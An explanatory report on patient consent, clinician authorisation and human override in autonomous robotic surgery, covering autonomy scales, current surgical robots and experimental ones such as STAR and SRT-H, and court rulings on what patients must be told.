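# Patient consent and human override in autonomous robotic surgery

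## What do consent, authorisation and override mean when a robot operates?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that moves instruments or directs energy at a patient's tissue. Most copy a surgeon's hand movements, but a smaller number carry out part of an operation themselves, such as milling a bone, while the surgeon watches. The patient is usually unconscious during the operation, so only an agreement made beforehand or the people in the room can protect the patient's wishes.

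A knee replacement shows how consent, authorisation and override fit together. Some days before the operation, the surgeon explains it and the patient signs a consent form. Planning software uses a scan of the leg to propose how much bone to remove and where. On the day, an anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep. The surgeon opens the knee, matches the scan to the actual bone, checks the plan and approves it. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor. If the leg shifts or the cutter strays, someone may stop the machine, but nobody may do so in time if the surgeon is looking elsewhere or reacts too late. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) note in *Surgery 4.0* that orthopaedic robots have for years milled bone by following a plan that the surgeon has validated.

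Informed consent is the patient's voluntary agreement to a procedure after learning its nature, risks and alternatives. It rests on self-determination, the patient's right to decide what happens to their body. Authorisation is a clinician's approval for the robot to start an operation or a particular step. Override is a human action that stops the robot, changes its action or takes control from it, withdrawing an approval that a clinician has already given.

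Consent, authorisation and override can each be present while another is missing. If the patient signed the form believing that the surgeon would hold the saw, the patient never agreed to the robot's part in the operation, even though the surgeon authorised the plan and the stop button may work perfectly. If the patient understood and accepted the robot's role, but the software revises the plan halfway through and the cutter follows a path the surgeon has not seen, the consent is valid but the surgeon has not authorised the new path. Override is missing if everyone has agreed to everything but the only person who could stop the robot cannot reach the button. Having one of the three does not make up for lacking another. For example, stopping the robot prevents the next cut, but the patient still has not consented to the robot's role.

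The phrase "without human consent" can mean that the patient did not consent to the robot's role, that no clinician approved a step the robot took, or that people had no working way to stop it. Each problem needs a different remedy. Better disclosure before the operation, for example, does not help a surgeon who cannot reach the controls.

The current problem is what a surgical robot does between one human approval and the next. No robot is known to have operated on a patient without a human having approved the operation.

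### Teleoperation and robot autonomy

In teleoperation, there is almost no interval between the surgeon authorising a movement and the robot making it. The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and makes no decisions or movements of its own. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) traces the standard form of teleoperation to the da Vinci system, introduced in 2000, whose instruments exactly replicate what the surgeon does at a control console. The surgeon authorises each movement by making it, and the instruments stop when the surgeon stops moving.

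Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot plans or carries out surgical actions without a person guiding each movement. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, place the important dividing line where human control changes from continuous to discrete. In their example, the surgeon indicates where a line of stitches should go, and the robot sews it on its own while the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed.

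How much can happen in that gap depends on whether the robot's behaviour is automatic or autonomous. Attanasio and colleagues describe automatic behaviour as predictable and only slightly adaptable to changed conditions, whereas an autonomous machine copes with large changes by replanning its task. A surgeon who approves an automatic sequence knows fairly well what will follow. When the robot can replan, the surgeon approves a starting point and some limits, and the actual movements may differ from anything on the screen at the time of approval. Both count as robot autonomy in the sense used here, because Gumbs and colleagues' point that the machine, not the hand, is altering the tissue applies to both.

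The patient has almost no part in this. A person using a rehabilitation robot often operates the machine that is treating them. In surgery, Attanasio and colleagues observe, the operator is always the surgeon, and the patient, often sedated, is the target. Patient agency, the patient's actual ability to shape, change or stop what is done, depends on choices made earlier or on somebody else.

### The LASR scale

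Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) adapted them into the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR) scale, which describes how surgeon and machine divide the work. Level 0 covers devices with no robotic equipment, so for surgical robots the scale runs from 1 to 5.

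| LASR level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Filters tremor, tracks tools, gives force feedback or constrains movement. Teleoperation belongs here. | Controls every movement and every instrument activation, directly and continuously. |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out and monitors a preprogrammed action for a specific task. | Supplies the information the action needs and selects the action, but does not steer it. |
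| 3. Conditional autonomy | Uses data such as scans to propose strategies for the individual patient, then carries out and monitors the approved one. | Chooses among the strategies or revises them, and approves the result. |
| 4. High-level autonomy | Generates plans, selects the best one and carries it out, with minor updates along the way. May ask for help when its uncertainty passes the safe limit. | Approves the plan and supervises. Can intervene, but the robot must be able to finish without it. |
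| 5. Full autonomy | Makes all decisions about the procedure, including those before surgery, and acts without prior approval from a surgeon. | May supervise and may intervene, but the robot must never need it. |

When moving from level 1 to level 2, the surgeon gives up continuous control, and with it the automatic override that comes from having a hand on the instrument. At level 3 the surgeon no longer writes the plan. At level 4 the surgeon no longer chooses among alternatives either, and can only approve or reject the plan. Authorisation disappears only at level 5, where the surgeon can still intervene. Lee and colleagues found no level 4 or 5 robots among those that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The level 2 and 3 robots they found all require the surgeon to review the automated actions or strategies and decide which ones the robot will carry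 out.

The scale's definitions allow a robot to change its plan after approval. A level 3 robot updates its strategies from live imaging, and a level 4 robot makes "minor updates" as it operates. The definitions don't specify when a minor update becomes a new plan, so an unapproved step could easily pass as a minor update. The patient's agreement is also not part of any level's definition, so a robot's level doesn't indicate whether the patient was told about the robot or accepted what it would do.

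### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

A level is also a crude summary of who is doing the work, so a patient told only that the hospital has "a level 3 robot" would learn very little. One reason is that authors grade the same work differently. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at level 0, while LASR puts it at level 1. Grades for bone milling vary far more. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* lists ROBODOC, an early milling robot, at level 0 for hip replacement in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacement in 2000. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) discusses ROBODOC's milling as level 2. Lee and colleagues place a later milling robot at level 3 because its software designs a procedure for each patient, and Gumbs and colleagues call supervised milling a level 4 action.

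A finer description comes from *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report (IEC/TR 60601-4-1) from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. It gives manufacturers non-binding guidance on devices with what it terms a degree of autonomy. According to the summary in Nagy and Haidegger's *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022), the degree of autonomy depends on four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. In the knee replacement, generating means working out possible ways to cut the bone, selecting means choosing one, executing means milling the bone, and monitoring means watching the bone, the cutter and the patient. A person or a computer can perform each function, or they can share it.

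This makes it possible to ask four questions about a robot, whereas its level answers only one. At LASR level 2, the surgeon generates and selects, while the robot executes and monitors under the surgeon's supervision. But the surgeon's physical role can still differ between robots at that level. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes two types of level 2 robot that dentists use to place implants. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon positions the arm in the patient's mouth before the automated drilling begins, whereas an active robot reaches the site by itself.

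The surgeon and the robot can also share a single function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) describes an assistant for endoscopic surgery, which its designers place at levels 2 to 3 of a closely related scale. The surgeon states an intention, and the system generates detailed motion goals from it, monitors the tissue and tools, and executes small manoeuvres that the surgeon can override at any time. Selection is shared, because the surgeon picks the task but the system may make limited choices about low-level movement within safety limits approved in advance. The surgeon has authorised those limits, but not each movement within them. This arrangement may well be sensible, but a form that says "the surgeon approves every step" would misdescribe it.

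A robot's level of autonomy is least informative about monitoring, because it doesn't indicate how difficult the monitoring is. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC with STAR, an experimental robot that has stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. They place both at level 2, where the robot performs a task under hands-free supervision. But the bone ROBODOC works on is rigid and stays where the scan showed it, whereas intestine moves with breathing and blood flow. A surgeon supervising STAR therefore has to look more often and judge whether the robot's adjustments are right.

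A robot's level of autonomy also changes as it works. LASR grades each robot by its highest capability, regardless of what it is doing at the time. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* notes that autonomy in surgery is rarely all-or-none across a whole procedure, and that researchers increasingly assess it task by task. The task is the more useful unit for consent and authorisation, because a person may be in control during one task but not another.

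The standards may soon move the other way. The International Organization for Standardization's project listing *Medical electrical equipment* shows that a replacement for the 2017 report is under development, with "level of autonomy" in its title where the old one had "degree". The listing does not show whether the replacement will keep the four functions. It would be a pity to lose them, because they show most clearly which decisions a surgeon has handed over.

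### When an override is informed

A stop button makes override possible, but informed override requires someone who understands what the robot is doing and has the time, means and authority to intervene. Ficuciello and colleagues use a similar idea, "meaningful human control", which they borrow from the debate over autonomous weapons. In that debate, the campaign group Article 36 argued in 2013 that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but does not exercise meaningful control. The surgical equivalent is a surgeon who taps "approve" on every plan the software produces, which Ficuciello and colleagues call perfunctory validation and do not count as control.

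The information a surgeon needs depends on the robot's level of autonomy. Even at level 1, a robot may apply virtual fixtures, software boundaries that guide or resist the surgeon's hand. These can work against the surgeon's intentions, so the surgeon must be able to tell a helpful correction from a mistaken one. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that at level 3 the surgeon must also understand the reasons for the proposed strategies well enough to compare them. That is harder if the strategies come from a machine-learning system that cannot explain them.

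The surgeon also needs enough time to act, and can understand a fault completely but still respond too late. The IEC report includes guidance on the operator's situational awareness and reaction time, and warns that increased autonomy has been a major contributor to fatal accidents in aviation. According to Nagy and Haidegger, the surgeon has to recognise and solve any problem at level 2. From level 3 upwards, the robot must also recognise unexpected events, and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. A surgeon who is asked to take over may have only a few moments to work out what has happened.

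To override a robot, a person needs a working control within reach, and the robot needs a safe state. This is the condition it enters when it stops, which its designers choose so that stopping does the least harm. Freezing on command may not help the patient if a needle is halfway through a blood vessel.

Authority is easy to overlook because in most accounts the surgeon has all of it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nurses and technicians position patients, watch for discomfort and notice details that robots miss. A nurse who sees a patient's leg slip has the information, and perhaps the time, to intervene, but has no informed override without permission to stop the robot. Wu and colleagues want roles clear enough to show who started a task, who approved an escalation, who performed the rescue and who remained accountable.

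A serious objection to always requiring the surgeon's informed approval is that a patient could die while the robot waits for it. Ficuciello and colleagues give the example of severe bleeding from a ruptured aneurysm (a burst bulge in an artery), where a robot might one day stabilise the patient faster than a surgeon could review a plan. They consider letting the robot start by default while the surgeon has a brief chance to veto, or even removing the surgeon's power to block a few narrowly defined emergency tasks. No robot has yet worked under the second arrangement. If one did, its permission to act would have to come from rules set in advance and, where possible, the patient's own prior agreement, rather than from the surgeon at that moment.

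Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that, as surgical robots become more autonomous, patients asked for consent may need to be told about the surgeon's powers to override the machine. They think this could be crucial in the early years of a new robot, when patients deciding whether to accept the risk have no reliable statistics on how it will behave and little other information.

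## Which surgical robots act without a person guiding each movement?

Surgeons already use several robots that remove or destroy tissue without a person guiding each movement. Each robot does one narrow job, such as milling a bone to a planned shape. A clinician approves the plan first and watches while the robot works. Most robots that stitch or dissect soft tissue on their own are still being tested on animals, although cataract robots have begun operating on patients.

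### Robots in use on patients

In the five procedures below, the clinician makes most of the decisions before the machine starts. Lee and colleagues describe the bone and hair robots, and Gumbs and colleagues describe laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, which destroys a target with focused radiation. In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) list what the surgeon decides before water-jet prostate surgery.

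| Procedure | What the clinician sets beforehand | What the machine does | What the clinician does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone milling for a new hip or knee (TSolution One) | Approves a plan that software has designed for the patient's anatomy, and matches it to the actual bone | Mills the bone to the planned shape | Watches the monitor and the cutting tool |
| Hair-follicle harvesting (ARTAS iX) | Approves the harvesting strategy | Tracks each follicle, adjusts for the patient's movements and extracts follicles at the angle it calculates | Supervises |
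| Water-jet removal of prostate tissue (AquaBeam) | Defines the cross-section of the prostate, the angle and depth of the jet, and the outline of the tissue to remove | Removes tissue inside those limits with a heat-free jet of water | Supervises throughout |
| Laser eye surgery to correct vision | Sets the lasers' parameters and docks the eye, which holds it in position | Cuts a flap in the cornea with one laser and reshapes the tissue beneath with another | Supervises in real time |
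| Radiosurgery on a target in the brain | Plans the target and the dose | Delivers the radiation | Supervises |

These jobs suit a machine because the target mostly stays where the plan places it. Bone is rigid, and docking keeps the eye still. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, similarly note that CyberKnife, a radiosurgery robot that treats brain and spine tumours, never touches the tissue and that its targets are enclosed in rigid bone. ARTAS is a partial exception because it has to follow a patient who may move.

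The surgeon therefore influences the result mainly through the plan. AquaBeam cannot cut outside the outline the surgeon has drawn, which protects the patient from a straying jet but not from a badly drawn outline. A surgeon who checks only that the machine is following the plan would miss an error in the outline.

Gumbs and colleagues add that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators monitor a patient, decide when to treat and deliver the treatment for years with no clinician involved. These devices work outside any surgical procedure, so they are not surgical robots. But people with these implants have already accepted treatment that nobody approves at the time.

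### How many robots go beyond assistance

Lee and colleagues searched FDA records up to December 2023 for surgical robots cleared since 2015. After screening 37,981 records, they identified 49 robots. They graded 42 at LASR level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Fifteen of the 49 were first cleared before 2015 and were cleared again for expanded capabilities.

Some of the seven robots above level 1 still leave most of the work to the surgeon. At level 2, CorPath GRX makes some automated movements to help steer instruments through blood vessels, but the surgeon drives it with a joystick. Senhance moves its own camera, and TMINI is a handheld bone tool that compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. Only the fourth level 2 robot, AquaBeam, removes tissue by itself. The level 3 robots are TSolution One, ARTAS and Mona Lisa, which proposes a plan for taking prostate samples and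 then positions the needle guide and a stopper for the needle. Based on these descriptions, only TSolution One, ARTAS and AquaBeam clearly cut or remove tissue without a hand guiding the tool.

A surgeon directly and continuously controls the 42 robots at level 1, but not a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches. The term the FDA has preferred since 2015, "robotically-assisted surgical devices", obscures such exceptions because it is meant to present every robot the agency has cleared as under a surgeon's direct and continuous control.

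Lee and colleagues found that the autonomy in these robots mostly relies on closed-loop control, in which a machine measures the result of its own movement and corrects it, rather than on machine learning. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and these features helped with tasks such as moving the camera, taking measurements and matching scans to the patient's body. The makers of three others, including ARTAS, advertised artificial intelligence that did not appear in the FDA's summary documents. Patients could therefore get a different idea of the same robot from its advertising than from the official summary.

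Clinical evidence was more common for the more autonomous robots. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but for only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

The count leaves out radiosurgery and focused-ultrasound robots because they need no incision, although they direct energy at tissue without a person guiding each movement. A single researcher did the screening. The count covers only the United States and stops in December 2023, so it misses any robots the FDA has cleared since. In March 2025, Khanna and colleagues reported that four level 2 robots and three level 3 robots were in clinical use, but they took those figures from the same review.

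In June 2026, the Shanghai company MedBot won European Union clearance for a teleoperated robot, as Chen (2026) reports in *Milestones for China's medical AI as robot wins EU nod*. Newly cleared robots are therefore not necessarily more autonomous than older ones.

### Why the same machine can be level 3 or level 4

Gumbs and colleagues place bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, while Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3. The two groups agree about what a milling robot does, but their levels for it differ because they grade different things.

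Gumbs and colleagues assign levels of autonomy according to who alters the tissue, the surgeon or the robot. They place both the milling robot and the eye lasers at level 4 because each runs a programmed sequence "under supervision but not by hand."

A robot's level on the LASR scale also depends on who chose the plan and whether the robot could finish without help. TSolution One fits level 3 because the surgeon can revise its plan, not just approve or reject it.

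Saeidi and colleagues summarise older scales that define a level 4 robot in two ways, either as one that makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision or as one that carries out complete procedures from a plan a human has approved. The second definition is close to how Gumbs and colleagues use the term, although a robot that mills the bone performs only part of a joint replacement.

Laser eye surgery could reasonably be graded level 2 on one reading and level 4 on another. Lee and colleagues do not grade it, but their level 2 covers preprogrammed actions for which the surgeon supplies the necessary information, which closely matches how Gumbs and colleagues describe the lasers.

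Authors who use the same scale can still grade the same robot differently. Khanna and colleagues use LASR and grade AquaBeam as level 3, because it performs the procedure without the surgeon's direct, real-time control. Lee and colleagues grade it as level 2. Their definitions support the lower grade, since the surgeon decides which tissue to remove.

Gumbs and colleagues prefer the higher grade because, they argue, medicine has accepted autonomous devices without calling them autonomous. They want hospitals to declare and check the autonomy of every tool in the operating room. A low grade could obscure the fact that no hand is on the instrument, but a high one could suggest that the machine is making medical judgements, even though Gumbs and colleagues describe its autonomy as programmed rather than learned. For a patient deciding whether to agree, knowing that the machine makes a cut chosen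 by the surgeon is more useful than either grade.

### STAR and bowel suturing in live pigs

Saeidi and colleagues used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to operate through small openings in the abdomen and join the cut ends of the small bowel in four live pigs. STAR has to follow the bowel as it moves with the animal's breathing.

Much of the operation remained human work. A surgeon cut the bowel and suspended the two ends inside the abdomen with temporary stitches. Fluorescent markers at the corners of the tissue then allowed STAR's cameras to track it. One robotic arm held the cameras and another held a motorised suturing tool. STAR's general procedure then went as follows:

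1. The operator asked for a plan. STAR waited for a pause in the breathing, scanned the tissue and generated two possible lines of stitches. It discarded plans that were unusable, for instance because the tool might collide with tissue.
2. The operator chose a plan and approved it.
3. STAR placed a stitch, waited for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
4. STAR scanned the tissue again. If the tissue had shifted by more than 3 mm, STAR told the operator to start a new plan, which the operator then had to approve. Otherwise it suggested carrying on with the old one.
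5. If a stitch had missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position on screen and repeated the stitch.

For the live animals, Saeidi and colleagues added more human control by having the operator fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle. The needle took half a second to pass through the tissue, during a pause in breathing that lasted just over one second. Someone who noticed a mistake after the needle fired would have had almost no time to stop it, so approval beforehand was the more useful safeguard.

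STAR placed 86 stitches in the four pigs. About two-thirds were right at the first attempt, and the other 29 needed manual adjustment. The surgeon who stitched a fifth pig by hand for comparison had to reposition the needle for 9 of 21 stitches. Saeidi and colleagues also report that STAR got 83% of its stitches right first time, but that was in tests on artificial bowel, where the tissue was easier to reach and the conditions were more controlled.

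After a week, the wounds had healed about equally well in all five animals. In a pressure test, two of STAR's four joins held to the limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch, as the surgeon's did, but the other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12. With only one pig for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether the robot caused the leaks.

STAR was also slower, averaging 62 minutes compared with about 26 for the surgeon. Planning accounted for 8.5 of those minutes and human supervision for about 10. The robot's part took about a quarter of the whole operation, which lasted roughly four hours.

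Khanna and colleagues place this version of STAR at level 3 because the surgeon selects from plans the robot generates. Ficuciello and colleagues graded STAR at level 2 in 2019, before this version. In the earlier experiments on bowel held outside the body, the operator had to monitor each sub-step, and STAR completed only 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment.

### SRT-H and the ex vivo gallbladders

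STAR follows a planning procedure that its engineers wrote, whereas the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) learned from recordings of people operating. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders ex vivo (outside a living body). It succeeded on all eight, none of which was in its training data.

The robot performed only the clipping and cutting portions of a gallbladder removal, according to the team's project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025). *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this part as 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder or placing a clip on one of the tubes attached to it. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each gallbladder.

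SRT-H consists of two models that control a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons ordinarily teleoperate. Every three seconds, a planning model processes recent camera images and produces an instruction in words. The instruction may name the next step or correct a mistake, such as by telling the robot to move its right arm right. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. The team trained both models on around 17 hours of recordings from 34 other pig gallbladders. In some recordings, people deliberately put the robot into a bad position and then showed how to recover.

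This training allowed the robot to correct itself. In one case on the project page, the clip applier wrongly reached for both tubes, and the planning model redirected it to one. Nobody steered the robot during the tests, but it paused automatically while people loaded new clips and swapped the clip applier for the cutter, which a surgical nurse would normally do. When Kim and colleagues write that the system worked "without human intervention", they are describing only its decisions and movements.

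SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level. According to the project page, failure becomes more likely as a procedure gets longer, because every step has to succeed. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time, all 17 would succeed only about 84% of the time. Tissue on a bench also doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but dye doesn't reproduce active bleeding. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother.

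STAR's operator approves a line of stitches and can see on screen where each one should go. SRT-H decides its next step as it works, so a surgeon would instead be approving a task and the robot's general competence at it. The team addresses this by making the robot easy to steer during the operation, including by spoken correction, but somebody still has to notice when it needs correcting.

### Newer work on live animals and patients

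Other teams have since reported learned systems working in living bodies. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that its researchers had automated several surgical tasks on a live animal, using software that ran on a surgical robot called Sentire (CUHK, 2025). According to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), the software learned in a computer simulation and then worked on real tissue without further training. Training in simulation avoids practising on animals or patients, but the robot's safety then depends on how closely the simulation resembles a living body.

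In a more ambitious test, MedBot's Toumai robot operated on the bile duct of a 30 kg pig on 24 December 2025, according to a company statement in The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that Toumai completed 88% of the steps on the first attempt and corrected the rest as it went.

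Both articles credit the robot with less than their headlines, which suggest that it did everything. The Daily Tribune attributes "key surgical steps" to the robot, and Firstpost refers to nearly the entire procedure. One pig and a company's own account show that the robot can do this work, but give little evidence of how often it would succeed.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a broad overview from May 2026, gives only two examples of autonomous surgery, STAR and SRT-H, both of which involve pig tissue. But robots with some autonomy had already operated on people's soft tissue, and not only in the prostate and eye procedures in routine use. Researchers have tested automatic aortic repair in four patients, and others have developed a robot for kidney tumours.

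Robotic cataract surgery, in which a robot helps replace the eye's clouded lens, has also reached first trials in people. In October 2025, the surgeon Uday Devgan performed ten operations with Polaris, a robot from Horizon Surgical Systems. Guttman Krader reports in *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that Devgan fully controlled the robot in five of them. In the other five, he combined control with supervision, so the robot moved without his guidance for part of each operation. Devgan reported no complications and excellent vision afterwards.

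Polaris scans the eye continuously during surgery with a 3D camera and optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image layers of tissue. Its software identifies the tissues and guides the arms. Lasers that correct vision, by contrast, carry out a sequence the surgeon has programmed. Guttman Krader does not specify which steps the robot performed under supervision, so the five mixed cases do not show how much of a cataract operation it can do alone. Ten operations are also far too few to reveal rare complications.

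By June 2026, Horizon had improved the software of the robot used in those operations and given it two arms that work inside the eye instead of one. Results from the October patients may therefore not apply to the next ones. Devgan expects surgeons to supervise every procedure, perhaps from a few thousand miles away, even when the robot needs no hands-on control. A surgeon at that distance could still send a command to stop, but could not pick up the instruments if the robot failed.

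### Teleoperated robots that sound autonomous

News reports often describe a robot as performing an operation when a surgeon is controlling it. ABC News' July 2026 headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, doesn't mention the surgeons who teleoperated the robots, though UC San Diego's title, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, does.

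In one operation, a humanoid robot removed a gallbladder with a human surgeon assisting at the table. In the other, two humanoids worked side by side. Surgeons controlled the robots' movements in both. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times, so the operations took much longer than they would have with existing surgical robots. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) also calls the work teleoperated. A humanoid under this kind of control is a level 1 robot, though it may look more independent than a set of arms on a stand. Michael Yip, one of the senior researchers, hopes to develop an autonomous surgical assistant, but the team did not test one in these operations.

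A robot can also appear to be working alone because the surgeon is away from the bedside. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) opens with a heart operation "performed by" a robot in Xiamen, China, with no staff in lead aprons at the table. The surgeon, Wang Yan, used a joystick and knobs at a console outside the room to repair a valve in a 74-year-old patient's beating heart. The robot pauses every 3 to 5 millimetres for the surgeon to confirm the next movement. Wang describes it as a precision tool that cannot make independent decisions or respond to emergencies.

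The hardware alone also doesn't determine whether a person guides each movement. SRT-H ran on a da Vinci, and surgeons also use Toumai for remote operations in which they control the instruments themselves. A patient who learns only the robot's name still doesn't know whether a surgeon or software will move it.

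## What must patients be told before they agree?

In the United Kingdom and parts of the United States, a surgeon must tell the patient about reasonable alternatives and any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Courts developed these rules in cases about human doctors. In 2006, Germany's highest civil court applied similar principles to ROBODOC, the bone-milling robot, and held that surgeons must also tell patients that a new method may carry unknown risks. It is less clear whether a surgeon has to mention a robot that performs a step but adds no risk.

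### The reasonable doctor and the reasonable patient

For much of the twentieth century, courts judged disclosure by what doctors usually told patients. A doctor who did not mention a risk was not negligent if other responsible doctors would not have mentioned it either.

The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) is the classic American decision against that standard. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon knew that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. Canterbury said the surgeon never mentioned this risk, and the surgeon testified that such a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs.

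The judges ordered a new trial. They doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and they thought that letting the profession set the standard would give it a decision that belongs to the patient. They held instead that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. A surgeon can leave out remote risks and those most people already know about, such as infection, but even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. The surgeon must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment.

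The UK Supreme Court established a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the lack of oxygen left the baby with cerebral palsy. The lower courts had concentrated on the very small risk of a severe injury, but the Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told Montgomery about the much larger risk of the shoulders getting stuck.

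Under *Montgomery*, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The judges added that percentages alone cannot determine whether a risk is material. A doctor has to explain things in a way the patient can understand, and reciting technical details or collecting a signature does not fulfil that duty. The judges also criticised the older idea that patients must ask, since a patient may not know there is anything to ask about.

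Doctors still have a large say in which alternatives count as reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient because she did not consider them appropriate. The UK Supreme Court held that professional practice determines whether a treatment is a reasonable alternative, according to *McCulloch* (2023), a summary by Crown Office Chambers, a group of barristers. But once doctors have identified the reasonable options, they cannot mention only the one they prefer.

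### Applying the tests to a step the robot performs

Robotic bone milling can go wrong in ways that cutting with a handheld saw cannot. The leg may move after the surgeon has matched it to the scan, or the robot may stop halfway. *Montgomery* suggests that surgeons should consider the chance of such an event as well as the chance of lasting injury. If a robot stopped partway through one operation in twenty and the surgeon finished safely by hand, the risk of injury might be tiny, but a patient could still care about the chance of a longer operation.

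The surgeon should usually mention the option of having the same operation with hand tools, provided that responsible surgeons still regard it as reasonable. *McCulloch* suggests that a surgeon in the UK might no longer have to offer it if responsible surgeons came to regard it as clearly inferior. When a robotic treatment has no manual equivalent, as with radiosurgery, the alternatives are different treatments, such as open surgery.

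A patient's own remarks can also affect what she should be told. If she tells the surgeon that she chose him for his steady hands, he knows she would probably care about a step in which his hands are not on the instrument. Under *Montgomery*, he would then have good reason to explain any risks of that step, even if most patients would not ask about them.

A surgeon can recommend the robot and explain why, but cannot stay silent about it for fear that the word "robot" will frighten the patient away from a more accurate operation. The surgeon in Canterbury and the obstetrician in Montgomery gave similar reasons for withholding information, and neither court accepted them. Both courts allowed exceptions for emergencies and for information that would itself seriously harm the patient's health, but neither exception applies just because the patient might choose differently.

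These tests give the weakest grounds for telling patients about the robot when it is as safe as the surgeon, because they concern risks and alternatives, and having a robot perform a step is not in itself a risk. Professional ethics may require more. Young (2023), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Related to Robotic Surgery*, notes that the American Medical Association's code does not directly address robotic surgery. But the code gives patients a right to discuss the benefits, risks and costs of appropriate alternatives, and Young takes this to include a comparison between robotic and traditional surgery. Under the code, doctors should also base innovations on sound evidence and not offer them until they have the necessary skills. A surgeon who followed the code would mention the robot even if it added no risk.

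A patient can also lose in court even if the surgeon should have said more. Under *Canterbury*, the patient can win only if the undisclosed risk occurred and caused harm, and a prudent person in the patient's position would probably have refused the treatment if properly informed. In *Montgomery*, the judges asked what Montgomery herself would probably have done, and concluded that she would have chosen a caesarean. If a robot is more accurate on average than a surgeon, a court might well decide that a prudent patient would have accepted it anyway.

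### The ROBODOC judgment

The patient in the Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006) received an artificial hip in September 1995, with ROBODOC milling the bone. The implant fitted exactly, but nerve damage during the five-and-a-half-hour operation impaired the movement of her leg and foot. She sued, claiming the doctors had treated her negligently and had not told her enough.

The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, did not consider using the robot negligent. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly compared its likely benefits and suspected drawbacks with those of standard treatment, and the comparison justifies it. The lower court had found that the robotic method was not inferior overall and that the clinic's surgeons were specially trained. The length of the operation was not evidence of a mistake, partly because setting up the robot and taking measurements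 added time.

The judges began from the principle that choosing a method is mainly the doctor's job. But the patient's self-determination requires the doctor to describe the options if equivalent methods carry different burdens, risks or chances of success. The clinic had explained both the manual and the robotic method and told the patient that the robotic one was new.

The judges held that the clinic should have told the patient that the new method might carry unknown risks. Doctors had first tried ROBODOC on patients in the United States in 1992, and this clinic had used it only since 1994. The judges reasoned that with a standard treatment, a general remark that unknown complications are always possible would only confuse or worry people. But patients offered a new method need that warning to choose between an operation with known risks and one that promises advantages but whose dangers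 are not fully known. In *Aktuelles Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs*, a commentary on the case, Erbsen (2006) points out that the warning can only be general, because nobody can describe an unknown risk in detail, but it still has to be unmistakable.

The patient lost because the doctors had warned her about the harm she suffered. One doctor had explained which nerves the operation might damage and how this could affect her legs, and another had repeated the warning two days before the operation. Both were describing the conventional operation, but the judges did not think this mattered. She had accepted the risk of nerve damage, so she could not claim compensation for it on the ground that the doctors had left out other risks that never materialized.

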